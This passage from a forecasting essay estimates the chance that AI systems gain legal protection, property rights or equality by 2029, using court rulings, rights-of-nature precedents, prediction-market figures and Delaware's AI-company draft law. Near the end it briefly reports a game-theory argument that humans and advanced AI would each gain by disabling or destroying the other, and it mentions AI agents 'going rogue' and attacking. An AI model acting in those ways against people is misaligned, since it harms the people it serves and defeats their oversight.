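The defeats are also limited evidence against legal rights for AI, because the judges were interpreting the wording of particular statutes. In the copyright case, the appeals court pointed to rules that make sense only for human authors, such as a term of protection that depends on the author's lifespan. It didn't have to decide whether Congress could make an AI system a legal person.

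Authorship and inventorship are only loosely connected to legal personhood, as companies show. Under US patent law a company can't be an inventor, but it can own patents. Under US copyright law it can count as the author of what its employees write. An AI system could therefore gain the right to own property even if courts never accepted it as an inventor, or be named as an inventor on a patent while remaining somebody's property. Thaler, in any case, wanted the patents for himself. The rulings are good evidence that judges will not interpret old statutes to include machines, so any rights granted by 2029 would probably come from a legislature.

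### How long rivers and animals have waited

The history of legal rights for other nonhumans gives a rough measure of how long a legal idea takes to become law. In 1972 the American law professor Christopher Stone published *Should Trees Have Standing?*, which proposed legal rights for forests, oceans and rivers. Standing is the right to bring a case to court. The idea was so unusual that he assured readers he was "quite seriously proposing" it. Liebman's history of the movement gives most of the dates below.

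| Law | Year | Years after Stone's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Navajo Nation law recognizing the rights of all creation | 2002 | 30 |
| Ordinance in Tamaqua Borough, Pennsylvania | 2006 | 34 |
| Ecuador's constitution | 2008 | 36 |
| New Zealand's law on the Te Urewera region | 2014 | 42 |
| New Zealand's law on the Whanganui River | 2017 | 45 |

It took 36 years after rights for nature were proposed for the first country to recognize them. Six countries and about fifty US municipalities now have some form of these rights, but hardly anyone has tested whether they can be enforced. In one test, a federal court struck down an ordinance in Toledo, Ohio.

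To apply these delays to AI, a forecaster has to choose a starting point. One candidate is 1992, when law professor Lawrence Solum published an article on whether an AI could be a legal person, for instance by serving as a trustee. Another is the European Parliament's 2017 resolution.

| Starting point | With Ecuador's delay | With the Whanganui River's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Solum's article, 1992 | 2028 | 2037 |
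| European Parliament resolution, 2017 | 2053 | 2062 |

The 34-year gap between the first and last cells comes entirely from choices that the evidence can't settle, so a defender of 2029 can pick the first cell and a sceptic can pick the last.

Stone's essay is also a doubtful starting point for some of the laws in the table. Many indigenous peoples regarded rivers and land as relatives long before 1972, and the Whanganui law settled Māori claims that go back to the nineteenth century. The delay is well over a hundred years if measured from those claims.

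The table also leaves out campaigns that have not yet succeeded, so an average of the successes alone is too short. American lawyers were arguing for animals as legal persons by the early 1980s, and more than forty years later no US court has agreed. Judges have rejected claims on behalf of whales and dolphins (2004), a chimpanzee (2014) and elephants in Connecticut (2019) and New York (2022). In January 2025 Colorado's Supreme Court ruled 6 to 0 that five zoo elephants could not challenge their confinement "because an elephant is not a person" (quoted in ABA Journal).

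Animals have done better in some courts outside the United States. Ecuador's Constitutional Court considered the rights of a woolly monkey named Estrellita, and an Argentine court declared a cougar a "subject of rights". A forecast of when any jurisdiction will first grant computers legal rights should therefore give an earlier date than a forecast for the United States alone. American cases are also a poor guide to what courts in Ecuador or Argentina will do.

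AI could gain legal personality faster than rivers did. Legislators now have models to copy, wealthy companies may see a use for this, and an AI system, unlike a river, can produce a request for rights in fluent English. But rivers had human advocates, such as the Māori, who had a claim against the government and a relationship with the river that the law could recognize. Most AI systems instead belong to companies that can already own property in their own names.

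The order of events is also less favourable to AI than to nature. Opponents of rights for nature have often reacted to a success. In November 2024, for example, voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River, and three months later a state legislator introduced a bill against rights for a long list of nonhumans, including AI. Idaho, by contrast, ruled out AI personhood before any government had granted it more than symbolically, so supporters there would have to repeal that law before they could pass their own.

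### How lawyers argue for and against early legal status

The best practical argument for early legal status is about incentives. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose work is described in AI Frontiers, argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could be useful because the law could then hold them accountable. If a system with its own goals broke the law, a court could take away the money and computing power it needs to pursue those goals. The system wouldn't have to be conscious for this to work, just as a company doesn't have to be conscious to be fined.

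Opponents would rather hold companies responsible. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof of fault, could compensate victims without making the AI a legal person. AI Frontiers concedes that an AI system with property rights could accumulate wealth and power at everyone else's expense, and that if AI systems could vote, one company could create an enormous number of voters by copying a program.

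The comparison with companies is also weaker than it looks. A fine changes a company's behaviour because it worries the people who own and manage the company. Whether losing money would change an AI system's behaviour depends on how the system works, and AI Frontiers acknowledges that nobody yet knows when legal incentives would succeed. Evidence about this would do more to settle the practical argument than another comparison with corporate law.

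One possible compromise draws on Roman law. Chesterman describes how some scholars look to the *peculium*, a fund that a slave could manage and trade with despite having no legal personality. An AI system could similarly operate with a fund set aside to compensate people it harms, while its owner remained the legal person. This would not give the system any rights, so it would not make the 2029 claim true.

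The moral argument for early legal status is that if AI systems turn out to be conscious, a law that denies them any standing could permit a great deal of suffering. AI Frontiers warns that such laws are hard to undo. The Regulatory Review more modestly proposes that Oklahoma could have barred AI personhood for ten years and then required legislators to vote again. None of the state laws or bills it reviewed has such an expiry date. Opponents of early status can answer that a mistaken grant of rights would also be hard to undo, particularly once AI systems owned property and had lawyers to defend it.

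The two sides disagree less about the next few years than their rhetoric suggests. AI Frontiers opposes the bans but thinks legal status is probably unwarranted for today's large language models, and Chesterman thinks every country should refrain from granting it for now. The most plausible early exception is a small-scale trial of narrow forms of legal status, which AI Frontiers recommends. Even a pilot covering a handful of AI systems in one jurisdiction could make the property version of the claim true by 2029 if it let a system hold title and sue in its own name.

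## Working out a probability for 2029

The debate version of the 2029 claim is already true, so only the protection, property and equality versions need a probability. A forecaster can take a platform's forecast for a similar event and adjust it for differences in date and wording, or split the event into conditions and multiply their probabilities. The arithmetic below is illustrative. The platform figures and survey results come from sources, but anything called an assumption is a guess that readers can replace with their own.

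### From a 2035 forecast to a 2029 one

The Metaculus question *Will AI be given legal rights or be protected from abuse* covers the whole United States and runs until 2035. On 27 December 2024, the combined forecast of 213 people was 22 percent, and the middle half of their forecasts were between 12 and 35 percent.

To turn a 22 percent chance by 2035 into a probability for 2029, a forecaster has to decide how the 22 percent is spread over the ten years. The simplest assumption is a constant yearly hazard, meaning that the event has the same chance of happening each year if it hasn't happened before. The chance that it doesn't happen within ten years is 78 percent, which equals the yearly chance that it doesn't happen raised to the tenth power. That yearly chance is therefore the tenth root of 0.78, or about 0.975, so the yearly hazard is about 2.5 percent. In general, if *p* is the probability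 over *T* years, the yearly hazard is *h* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*), and the probability over *t* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*.

2029 begins 25 months after the start of December 2026 and ends 37 months after it. The formula gives a probability of 5 percent by the beginning of 2029 and 7 percent by the end, so reading "by 2029" as "by the end of 2029" raises the answer by almost half.

The Metaculus figure had fallen by autumn 2025, when it appeared as 18 percent in the list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Before 2025, will laws be in place requiring that AI systems* (2019) and as 15 percent beside Metaculus' *In the 2021 AIMS survey, what percentage of US adults agreed* (2022). With a constant hazard, the passage of time alone would have lowered it to about 20 percent, so forecasters had probably also become slightly more doubtful. Manifold traders were more confident, putting a market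 with the same wording at 36 percent on 9 May 2026, according to the related markets listed beside Manifold's *Will an animal in the US be recognized as a person*.

| Starting figure for "before 2035" | Yearly hazard | By the start of 2029 | By the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2024: 22% | 2.5% | 5% | 7% |
| Metaculus, autumn 2025: 18% | 2.1% | 4% | 6% |
| Metaculus, autumn 2025: 15% | 1.8% | 4% | 5% |
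| Manifold, May 2026: 36% | 5.0% | 10% | 15% |

A constant hazard probably puts too much of the chance in the early years. AI systems are becoming more capable and more people are growing attached to them, so a law is more likely in 2034 than in 2027. If the ten-year total stays at 22 percent, a higher hazard in the later years requires a lower one now. If the hazard starts from zero at the end of 2024 and rises linearly, the chance is 3 percent by the start of 2029 and 5 percent by the end of that year. If the hazard doubles every two years instead, the chances are about 2 and 3 percent.

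A stricter question gives some evidence that forecasters expect the hazard to rise. In March 2025, the 26 people who had answered Metaculus' *When will U.S. law recognize an artificial entity as a natural person?* (2023) put the chance at 25 percent by November 2041 and 50 percent by October 2050. This implies an average hazard of 1.7 percent a year until November 2041 and 4.5 percent a year over the next nine years.

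However, the chance of a law passing isn't spread evenly over time. When a legislature takes up a bill in a particular session, most of the probability can fall within a few months, and this may happen in Delaware in 2027. The state announced its plan for companies run by AI in mid-2026, after the date of every figure in the table.

### What the broad wording lets in

The criteria behind the 22 percent are generous enough that a single city council could meet them. Leibowich (2023) quotes them in *Seeing the Future Through Fiction*. The event happens if any federal, state, county or city government in the United States serving a population over 25,000 either recognizes any legal rights for AIs or regulates people's behaviour with the explicit aim of protecting the welfare of computer programs.

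Jared Leibowich, a superforecaster, put the probability at 75 percent, far higher than the other forecasters did. He had reached 80 percent because he was impressed that over a third of US adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, and he suspected that most Americans would believe AI was sentient by 2035. He and a student then had GPT-4 write a city's charter of AI rights to see what such a law would have to contain. The draft exposed practical problems, such as having to test each system for sentience and decide what to do about a system whose hardware was in another state. He lowered his forecast to 75 percent and wrote that he would have cut it by a much larger proportion if the question had counted only action by the federal government.

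Assuming a constant hazard, a 75 percent chance between mid-2023 and 2035 works out to about 11 percent a year, or 31 percent between December 2026 and the end of 2029. Leibowich's forecast depends on a change in public belief that had not appeared in the AIMS surveys by late 2024. It also assumes that legislation would quickly follow public support, but most policies that a third of voters support never become law.

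The protection and property versions of the 2029 claim exclude cities and counties, and a trivial right doesn't satisfy either version. But both can come true in any country. The table adjusts the 7 percent for these differences, and every step after the first is an assumption.

| Step | Protection | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus question, by the end of 2029 | 7% | 7% |
| Remove the half that would come from cities and counties | 3.5% | 3.5% |
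| Keep only the acts that meet the stricter criteria (40% for protection, 20% for property) | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Triple the result to allow for the rest of the world | 4.2% | 2.1% |

For the United States alone, the probabilities of the two stricter versions are only a fifth and a tenth of the headline figure. If these assumptions are roughly right, someone who quotes the Metaculus forecast as the chance that computers will be able to own property in America overstates that chance about tenfold.

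### Prices set by five or six traders

Manifold has markets on narrower legal questions, but the one on property rights has too little trading to make such adjustments unnecessary. *Will the US recognize AI property rights under federal law before 2040?* has careful criteria. An AI system must gain at least two of three abilities under federal law: to own assets, keep financial accounts and carry out transactions in its own name. State laws don't count. The price is 38 percent, but only five people have traded, and their trades total 431 units of Manifold's play money. Manifold offers new users 1,000 units to start with, so one newcomer could bet more than all five combined.

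The price also conflicts with that of a broader market. Manifold's *Will some AIs have a right to own property* covers the United States until 2050, and its 25 traders put the chance at 30 percent. A federal law passed before 2040 would satisfy both markets, so the broader one's price should be at least as high.

In a busy market, traders would quickly remove the discrepancy. If a winning share pays 100, a trader could buy "no" in the federal market for 62 and "yes" in the broader one for 30, spending 92. The "yes" pays 100 if federal law recognizes AI property rights before 2040, and the "no" pays 100 if it doesn't, so the trader gains at least 8 either way. Such purchases would lower the price of "yes" in the federal market and raise it in the broader one. But the gain is in play money and may not arrive until 2040 or later, so hardly anyone has a reason to make the trade.

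Manifold's *When will US Supreme Court hear a case on AI legal personhood?* gives a 10 percent chance for the 2020s and 45 percent for the 2030s. The market has six traders and a total volume of 222. Even accurate probabilities would be little help in judging the 2029 claim, because the court could hear a case and then rule against the AI system.

Wording and dates can also make a Manifold price look more impressive than it is. In May 2026 one market gave a 35 percent chance that some country's government would recognize an AI as a "person" deserving of some rights before 2029. Another gave only 22 percent for legal personhood in any country by the end of 2030, even though it allows two more years. The first market may count a ceremonial announcement like Sophia's citizenship. Manifold's *Will at least some AIs receive legal protections against cruelty* stands at 73 percent, but it runs until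 2050. If the chance is the same each year, that implies about 16 percent by the end of 2029. This market is also small, with 21 traders.

A forecaster can still use the criteria from these markets, but the 213 people on Metaculus are a better source for a starting probability.

### Multiplying the conditions for protection

The second method starts from the events that would have to happen. The protection version requires three. Each probability in the table is an assumption and is conditional on the earlier events having happened.

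| Condition | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Enough people in some country or state believe that an AI system can feel | 20% | 60% |
| A legislature or court there forbids owners to mistreat such systems | 5% | 20% |
| The law is in force, or the judgment final, by the end of 2029 | 40% | 70% |
| All three | 0.4% | 8.4% |

For the first condition, the best starting point is the 17 percent of US adults who thought in late 2024 that sentient AI already existed. The high figure is 60 percent because only one country or state needs to be convinced.

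For the second condition, the opinions of law professors help estimate how courts might rule. *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* (2021) cites a survey of 500 law professors from the English-speaking world, in which just over a third saw a reasonable legal basis for letting sentient AI bring lawsuits. But a judge would first have to accept that the system was sentient. In a separate survey of professors at leading US law schools, only about 6 percent counted any AI as a person under the law. According to AI Frontiers, the American bans mainly stop judges from recognizing AI personhood. Traders on Manifold also seem to expect a long wait. The market *When will a US court first rule that an AI is legally* counts any kind of legal personhood, including the kind companies have, and had an expected date of 2050 in May 2026.

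Delaware's experience shows why the third condition matters. In July 2025 its governor signed a resolution asking the state's AI Commission to draft a law by January 2026 for a supervised trial of AI in business (DeRobertis, *Gov. Meyer signs resolution to test AI in key industries*). Lawmakers now expect to consider a bill in January 2027. A similar one-year delay would take up a third of the time left before the end of 2029.

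The high result is 21 times the low one, although the estimates for any single condition differ by no more than a factor of four. Multiplying the probabilities compounds small disagreements, so two reasonable people can easily end up this far apart.

### Delaware and the property version

The right to own property needs a separate calculation, because a legislature could grant it without believing that any machine has feelings. *AI Rights for Human Safety* supports granting it and uses game theory to argue that, under present law, humans and advanced AI systems would each do best by disabling or destroying the other, though both would lose heavily in the conflict. Giving AI systems the basic private-law rights that companies have could reduce that danger.

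Delaware is considering a draft law that looks similar. It would create the "Artificial Intelligence Company", with an AI agent as manager and no need for directors or employees. A person or another company would supply the capital and, in most cases, would not be liable for the new company's debts. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* says that the agent itself could own assets and file lawsuits, and WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* calls this "a type of legal personhood". If that is right, the law would make the property version true.

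The law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) describes the draft differently. In its account, the company owns the property, signs the contracts and goes to court in its own name, while the AI directs it. The criteria for the property version exclude this arrangement. A lenient judge might still count it as "any legal rights for AIs" on Metaculus, so the broad question could resolve as true while the strict one stayed open.

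Whether the bill will pass is also uncertain. The governor and the secretary of state support it. Law professors have asked who would pay for the harm such companies cause, and a state senator said that recent incidents of AI agents going rogue gave her "a lot of pause". The chair of the US House Oversight Committee has demanded documents about the plan. The probabilities below are again assumptions.

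| Condition | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware enacts its plan by the end of 2029 | 30% | 60% |
| The final text lets the AI system itself own property and sue | 2% | 10% |
| Both | 0.6% | 6% |
| Some other country or state grants these rights | 0.5% | 3% |
| Delaware or another place does | 1.1% | 8.8% |

The trial's time limit should not affect the result. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless lawmakers extended it, so a version passed in mid-2027 would still be in force at the end of 2029.

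If a property law has a 1 to 5 percent chance of also containing the two further rights that equality requires, the probability of equality by 2029 is between 0.01 and 0.4 percent.

### Choosing a figure

The platform method gave 4.2 percent for protection and 2.1 percent for property, and both figures fall inside the ranges from the second method. This agreement is weak confirmation, because anyone who picks the assumptions for the second method already knows the results of the first. The platform figures draw on many people's judgement but predate the Delaware plan. The second method's multiplied probabilities reflect that plan but depend on one person's guesses.

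| Version | By the start of 2029 | By the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | 2% | 3% |
| Property | 2% | 3% |
| Equality | Under 0.1% | 0.1% |

If protection and property are roughly independent, the chance that at least one comes true by the end of 2029 is about 6 percent. An estimate of 2 or 12 percent would not be obviously wrong, but someone who gave 35 percent would need to name the country and the bill they had in mind.

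### Events that should change the estimate

The figures in the table start from a 3 percent probability each for protection and property by the end of 2029. They are rough judgements, meant to show which news should change the probabilities a lot and which should hardly change them.

| Event | Change |
|---|---|
| Delaware's sponsors introduce a bill that gives property rights to the AI system itself | Property rises to about 40% |
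| Delaware passes a law under which the company owns everything | Property falls to about 1% |
| Congress stops states from creating companies run by AI | Property falls to 1–2% |
| A government with a parliamentary majority introduces a bill against mistreating AI systems, binding on owners | Protection rises to about 50% |
| A single legislator introduces such a bill | Protection rises to about 4% |
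| A new survey finds that a third of US adults think sentient AI exists | Protection rises to about 5% |
| Another US state bans AI personhood | Almost no change |

The published text of the law in the second row would settle who owns the property, so Delaware would have little reason to pass a second law with a different answer. The estimate would then have to depend on other jurisdictions, even though newspapers would probably report the Delaware law as a breakthrough for AI rights.

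Kentucky could supply the event in the last row. LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel has requested a bill for 2027 that would prevent AI from being considered a person. A ban in Kentucky would rule out only one of the several hundred countries, states and provinces where the claim could come true, and it would matter much less than a ban in Delaware.

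Leibowich expects people to become less willing to grant rights if AI proves dangerous, so a serious attack by AI agents could lower the chance of protection. The same attack could raise the chance of property rights, because it might strengthen the argument for giving AI systems property that a court could take away.

The estimate should also fall after an uneventful year. If 2027 ends with no relevant law and no serious bill, and we assume the yearly chance stays constant, each 3 percent estimate falls to about 2 percent because a third of the time has passed.
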